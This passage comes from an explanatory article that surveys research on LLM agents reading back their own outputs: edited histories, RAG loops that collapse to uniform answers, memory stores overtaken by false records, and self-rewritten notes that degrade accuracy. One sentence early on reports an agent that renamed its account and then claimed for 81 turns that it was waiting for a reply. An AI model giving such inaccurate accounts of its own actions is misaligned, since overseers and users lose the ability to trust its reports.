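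Three failed actions inserted a quarter of the way through lowered success by 8.2 percentage points, and three neutral turns lowered it by 5.6. Across all the settings, the failed actions lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than the neutral turns did. This effect of the errors is real but far smaller than the 33-point gap in ordinary runs. Most of that gap probably arises because hard tasks cause both invalid actions and failure, and because some runs contain many more than three failed actions.

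Invalid actions leave the environment unchanged, but other mistakes alter it, and removing those mistakes from the agent's context would not undo them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that renamed the account it was using, then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply and never restored the account.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, studied this problem with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The agents had to fill in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals. The researchers stopped other models' runs at 319 points where the grid contained a wrong entry, edited the history and had one of the two models take over. They measured how many of the next few entries that needed attention were correct at the end:

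| History | Correct entries (%) |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50 |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the correct value | 44 |
| Unedited, plus a note without useful information | 51 |
| Unedited, plus a note identifying the error and giving the correct value | 66 |

Correcting the history helped in the running-total task because the total existed only in the text. Here the wrong entry was still in the grid, and the rewritten history gave the agent no reason to fix it. The experiment shows that two more recent models can use an accurate record of an error, which would be lost if the error were deleted from the history. This also matters for the notes and memories that agents keep between tasks. The experiment doesn't measure self-conditioning, however, because no version had both a correct history and a correct grid.

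## A system that reads back articles, notes and memories it wrote

Many assistants now search the web and read the results before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A model could therefore answer from articles it wrote itself, without anyone intending it. Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this loop in *RAG Collapse* with three families of commercial models.

Each simulation started with a question and real web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for it in January 2026. In every round, a model answered the question ten times from its current sources, then expanded one or more of the answers into online articles, with instructions not to change the answer. Its weights stayed fixed throughout. The simulations differed in how the articles returned:

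- *Replace All*: ten new articles replaced all the sources in every round, for 10 rounds.
- *Replace One*: one new article replaced one original page in each round, for 20 rounds. No original pages remained after the first ten.
- *Search*: one new article per round joined a pool that kept all the original pages, for 30 rounds. A search tool chose the ten most relevant passages from the pool.

Some questions asked for a comparison, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco, and others asked for advice, such as how to improve one's personal branding. Druck and Smith counted a comparison question as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same items, and an advice question as collapsed when GPT-5.2 judged every pair of answers it checked to be paraphrases. In a control without model-written articles, the answers varied only as much as expected from ordinary sampling.

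Of 1,528 simulations, 1,216 (80 per cent) ended in collapse. The table shows the percentage of questions that had collapsed in the first round, before the model read any of its own articles, and in the last round.

| Simulation and model | Comparisons, first → last round (%) | Advice, first → last round (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Replace All, GPT-5.2 Chat | 3 → 88 | 30 → 91 |
| Replace One, GPT-5.2 Chat | 3 → 88 | 21 → 95 |
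| Search, GPT-5.2 Chat | 2 → 77 | 32 → 75 |
| Search, GPT-5.2 | 7 → 74 | 8 → 83 |
| Replace One, Gemini 3 Pro | 3 → 80 | 7 → 69 |
| Replace One, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 → 92 | 11 → 98 |

Gemini and Claude started from different web pages than the GPT models, so the table is not a fair ranking.

The Search simulation keeps everything in the pool, as retraining on accumulated data does, but collapse still occurred. The model reads only ten passages at a time, however large the pool is, and the search tool returned the model's own articles more often than expected from their share of the pool.

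### The best Twitch streamers

One of the questions was "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" (Twitch is a site for live video). In the first round, all ten of GPT-5.2's answers mentioned Kai Cenat, five mentioned xQc and two mentioned Squeezie. Druck and Smith then ran Replace One. By the fifth round, every streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. xQc was in all ten, and Ninja, whom the model had often mentioned at first, was in none. When they ran the question nine times, different streamers remained each time.

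If the model mentioned each streamer as often as its sources did, the loop would have the martingale property, and xQc's share would still average one half across many runs. But an item usually appeared in a larger share of the models' answers than of their sources, and this share levelled off once about five of the ten sources mentioned the item. An item in half of the sources can therefore appear in most of the answers, and then in most of the next articles. The coin predictor that always records "heads" drifts in the same way.

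The loop also removed items that the model had named consistently. Items that appeared in all ten of the first answers dropped out 7 to 10 per cent of the time. In a run about the best video games of all time, *Half-Life* went from appearing in all ten answers to appearing in none.

### Do models prefer their own writing?

When only one of the five to ten sources was an article the model had written (Replace One), 23 per cent of comparison questions had already collapsed, compared with 29 per cent when all of them were (Replace All). The model also cited its own articles at a rate of 39 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for original pages that a detector classified as AI-generated and 7 per cent for pages classified as human-written.

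To check whether the model's own articles were better sources, Druck and Smith had GPT-5.2 rate every source on eight qualities. Among sources with full marks for relevance, organisation and answering the question directly, the model's own articles still had a citation rate of 38 per cent, against 13 per cent for the original pages. After adjusting for all eight ratings, they estimated that being self-written added 26 percentage points to the citation rate, while being AI-generated added nothing.

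This is good evidence that something other than general quality or an AI-like style leads the model to cite its articles, but it does not show that the model favors them because it wrote them. Each article also restates an answer that the model had already put together from all the sources, so a summary of the same sources by a person or another model might be cited just as often. Druck and Smith suggest testing whether one model cites another's articles too often, but they have not yet done so.

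Druck and Smith both work for Graphite, a marketing company whose prompt-tracking tool supplied some of the questions, and their study concentrates on the product and brand comparisons that marketers care about most. The simulations add no new human writing, which would bring in variety on the real web. They also ran most questions only once, so the overall rate of collapse is much more reliable than the result for any one question. Even when all ten lists match, some variety may remain, because an item with a 95 per cent chance of being mentioned would appear in all ten answers 60 per cent of the time.

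Nobody knows how often AI systems read back their own writing. Druck and Smith estimate that 43 per cent of the pages ChatGPT cited when answering their questions in June 2026 were AI-generated, but they could not tell how many of them ChatGPT itself had written.

### A store that fills with the model's own answers

An agent that saves its conclusions and searches them later can create the same loop without publishing anything. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, tracked how errors spread in such a store:

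1. The store starts with ten records about a made-up fact, such as a figure for an invented company. In the main experiment, one record gives the correct number and nine give a number with one wrong digit.
2. A program draws eight records at random and asks a model a plain question about the fact.
3. The program adds the model's answer to the store and repeats the process 150 times. It never deletes a record.

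The share of false records can therefore never exceed 159 out of 160. The experiment covered five open models, the largest with 27 billion weights, and tested each on 44 facts. In 173 of the 220 runs, most of the records were false at the end. The stores were rarely mixed, and only seven runs ended with between 35 and 50 per cent false records. The average share of false records was 79 per cent, but only 8 per cent of the runs finished within 10 percentage points of it.

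No runs ended with a middling share of false records because the models were more likely to answer falsely when they had read more false records. A model that answered falsely 30 per cent of the time, whatever it read, would add about 45 false records to the original nine, for a total of 54 out of 160, or 34 per cent. When Chen and colleagues simulated such a model, 113 of 300 runs ended with between 35 and 50 per cent of records false.

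Two runs of the same model, Gemma-3-27B, ended very differently, although seven of the first eight records it read in each run were false. In one run, it still gave the correct number after reading them and went on to do so in 148 of its 150 answers, leaving 7 per cent of the store false. In the other, it copied the false number and repeated it in 146 of its answers, leaving more than 99 per cent of the store false.

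The difference may not be luck, because the two runs were about different made-up facts. In a sample of nine facts, the choice of fact accounted for about 69 per cent of the variation in outcomes, so some wrong numbers may be easier to accept than others. Chen and colleagues do not have a full explanation. At the starting mix, four of the five models tended on average to reduce the share of false records, yet the share rose in most of their runs.

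Starting with mostly correct records did not guarantee a good outcome either. In a smaller test of one model, the records became mostly false in half of the runs, although nine of the first ten were correct. Larger models did not solve the problem, and the records became mostly false in all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The use of made-up facts, about which a model has no prior information, is one limit on how far these figures apply to real agents. Chen and colleagues also tested 36 real capital cities. When all eight records were false, the models repeated the false answer 100 per cent of the time for made-up facts, 71 per cent for the capitals least familiar to the models and 41 per cent for the most familiar.

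Records were also chosen at random, whereas real agents usually search for the most relevant ones. When Chen and colleagues used such a search, it kept returning the same records. Among runs that started with 10 per cent false records, the share that became mostly false fell from 53 to 3 per cent. Among those that started with 90 per cent false records, the share rose from at least 90 per cent to 100 per cent. The search therefore seems to preserve whatever the store contained at the start. However, this test covered only two models, with ten runs each per setting.

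Since the program never deletes a record, the correct one stays in the store. In a separate test with stores in which 90 per cent of the records were false, the model Phi-4 gave the correct number 23 per cent of the time. When it answered eight times, drawing new records each time, at least one answer was correct for 75 per cent of the stores. An agent's answers can therefore get much worse even though its store has lost no information.

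### Rewriting one text repeatedly

Some systems keep only the latest version of a text. If a fixed model sees nothing but that version, the process is a *Markov chain*, which means the probabilities for the next version depend only on the current one. Geng and colleagues used this idea to analyse repeated rephrasing and translation.

Suppose a sentence has three possible wordings, A, B and C. The model rewrites A as B 60 per cent of the time and as C the other 40 per cent. It rewrites B as A 60 per cent of the time and as C the other 40 per cent, and it rewrites C as A or B equally often.

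If the model always chooses the most likely rewrite, a text that starts as A becomes B, then A again, and so on, and C never appears. Any such chain with a finite number of possible texts eventually repeats a text and then goes through the same cycle forever. If the model instead samples from its probabilities, it keeps producing all three wordings, and C makes up 29 per cent of the texts in the long run.

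Variety can still disappear with sampling. If the model always returned C unchanged, every chain would eventually reach C and stay there. After ten rewrites, only 0.6 per cent of chains that started at A would not yet have reached it. Variety therefore disappears when rewrites lead into a small group of texts and never leave it, and grows when many copies of one text can spread across several wordings that lead to one another.

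Real models seem to do some of both, producing new wordings and returning to old ones. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each of 450 opening sentences in a chain of 500 successive rewrites, using random sampling. On average, a sentence from a news article had 31 distinct versions after 50 rewrites and 163 after 500. In the last 50 rewrites, about two thirds of the chains from books and film scripts and three quarters of those from news still produced new wordings. But between 5 and 11 per cent of the chains, depending on the source, had narrowed to three wordings or fewer. They also estimate that most chains spent 62 to 74 per cent of their time on about ten recurring sentences.

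Switching between two prompts produced more distinct sentences than using one prompt throughout, though some sentences still recurred. But new wording does not mean that the content has survived. An agent that rewrites its notes can recover a lost detail only if it sees the same evidence again or kept the original.

### Notes that get worse as the agent learns more

Many agents rewrite their notes after each task, condensing what happened into general lessons and merging these with earlier ones. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from examples. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without notes. They then had it write notes on these puzzles while it could see the correct solutions, and try to solve them again.

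The model still solved every puzzle when it wrote its notes from all of them at once, but when it updated the notes after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to a little over half by the tenth pass. The notes were based on the same correct solutions in both cases, so the repeated updates caused the drop.

The starting score of 100 per cent is probably too high because the researchers selected puzzles the model had already solved. In a larger and more informative test, with 33 puzzles and ten runs, average accuracy on a single attempt was 58.5 per cent without notes, 55.1 per cent after one pass of updates and 38.5 per cent after ten passes.

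Zhang and colleagues also let newer models manage their own notes, with freedom to edit or delete anything. GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent without notes, peaked at 80 per cent and fell to 68 per cent after 400 steps. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28 to 40 per cent, then fell to 18 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40 to 58 per cent, then fell to 48 per cent, a net gain of 8 points. Comparing the last score with the best one exaggerates the decline, because the best score is partly luck, but GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both ended 10 points below their starting scores.

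The researchers found that the notes went wrong in several ways. The model merged lessons from different kinds of puzzle, or dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. When it saw only one kind of puzzle, its notes fitted those examples too closely to work on slight variations. In an online shopping task, deleting one bad lesson improved the agent's results, because the lesson had kept the agent clicking "Next" instead of "Buy Now".

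A note can also introduce an error by linking facts that are each true. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) gives the example "The user moved to Boston because of the new job". The user might have mentioned both the move and the job in earlier conversations without saying that one caused the other. Once a note contains a false claim, later rewrites can preserve it, a problem that *KEEPER* (2026) calls self-consistency bias.

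### Keeping the originals

The most consistent remedy in these experiments is to keep the original records. Zhang and colleagues compared several ways for GPT-5.4 to update its notes after each puzzle, then tested it after 400 steps:

| What the model may do | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2 |
| Add notes, with earlier notes in view | 50.0 |
| Add and delete notes, but not rewrite them | 64.0 |
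| Add notes, with earlier notes hidden | 70.0 |
| Keep the original records and write no notes | 76.6 |

Hiding the earlier notes while the model wrote new ones raised accuracy from 50 to 70 per cent. Seeing the old notes therefore seems to make the new ones worse, even when the model cannot edit the old ones. But original records take up more and more space, and the researchers expect agents to need summaries eventually.

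A compromise is to write lessons only when a task needs them. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) had agents store records of past tasks, draw advice from the relevant ones, and discard the advice after use. Across nine combinations of three models and three kinds of task, these agents succeeded 59.9 per cent of the time on average. Agents that stored only original records succeeded 53.5 per cent of the time, those that stored only lessons 49.0 per cent, and those that stored both 49.3 per cent.

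The method with temporary advice also chose between several kinds of advice, which could explain part of its lead. A narrower comparison changed only whether the agent kept its advice for later tasks. Discarding the advice raised success in all four settings. The gain was 28 points for Llama-4-Scout on simulated household tasks, but only 3.3 points for Qwen3-Coder-Next on the same tasks.

### Deleting, checking and labelling

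Deleting notes can help: Zhang and colleagues report that allowing deletion raised accuracy from 50 to 64 per cent. However, Wang and colleagues point out that deleting a bad lesson leaves behind the records of tasks in which the agent followed it, and the agent may later draw the same lesson from those records. They found a statistical association between flawed old lessons and flawed new ones, which is consistent with this but does not prove it. Compared with simply storing lessons, AutoRefine, an existing method that prunes and refines them, did better in only one of six settings and worse in four, though it also differed in other ways.

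Checking notes before storing them has had mixed results. Liu and Zhao collected 391 notes that models had written about conversations, and 78 of the notes were not supported by those conversations. Models used as verifiers accepted 59 to 89 per cent of the unsupported notes. Qwen3-30B accepted 85 per cent when it saw only the passages that the note cited, and 77 per cent when it saw more of the history and checked each claim and relation separately, but this difference could be due to chance. Models also judged which notes were supported, so the exact rates are uncertain.

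A wider search helped verifiers keep good notes. About 60 per cent of the notes that seemed unsupported by their citations had support elsewhere in the history. Gemma-4-31B kept 58 per cent of these notes as the verifier, and 96 per cent when it was shown more of the history. A record of where a note came from is therefore useful, but a true note can look false if that record is incomplete.

Chen and colleagues tested a check that needs fewer resources and accepts a new answer only if it agrees with the majority. Like majority-vote reward, this check measures only agreement. It did no harm when the store was mostly correct, but when the store was mostly false, it rejected the corrections and left every model's store about 99 per cent false.

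They also marked records by source, which made a difference only when the marks were related to whether the records were true. The learner in the echo-chamber game provably benefits from recognising its own outputs because all the other labels are correct. In this store, nine of the ten records that the model did not write are false, so a model that trusted outside records over its own would do worse.

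Correct records from outside add new information, and they help more when they arrive earlier. Chen and colleagues replaced 15 of the model's 150 answers with the correct number. Without these corrections, 7 of 15 runs became mostly false. The count fell to 3 when the correct records came first, 5 when they were spread evenly and 6 when they came last. An early record has more influence because the store is still small. If 90 per cent of records are false, adding one correct record to ten others lowers that share to 82 per cent, while adding one to 150 lowers it only to 89.4 per cent. The three schedules ranked the same in a larger experiment with 220 runs of each, but the size of the benefit is less certain, because the share of uncorrected runs that became mostly false was 47 per cent in the small sample and 79 per cent in the large one.
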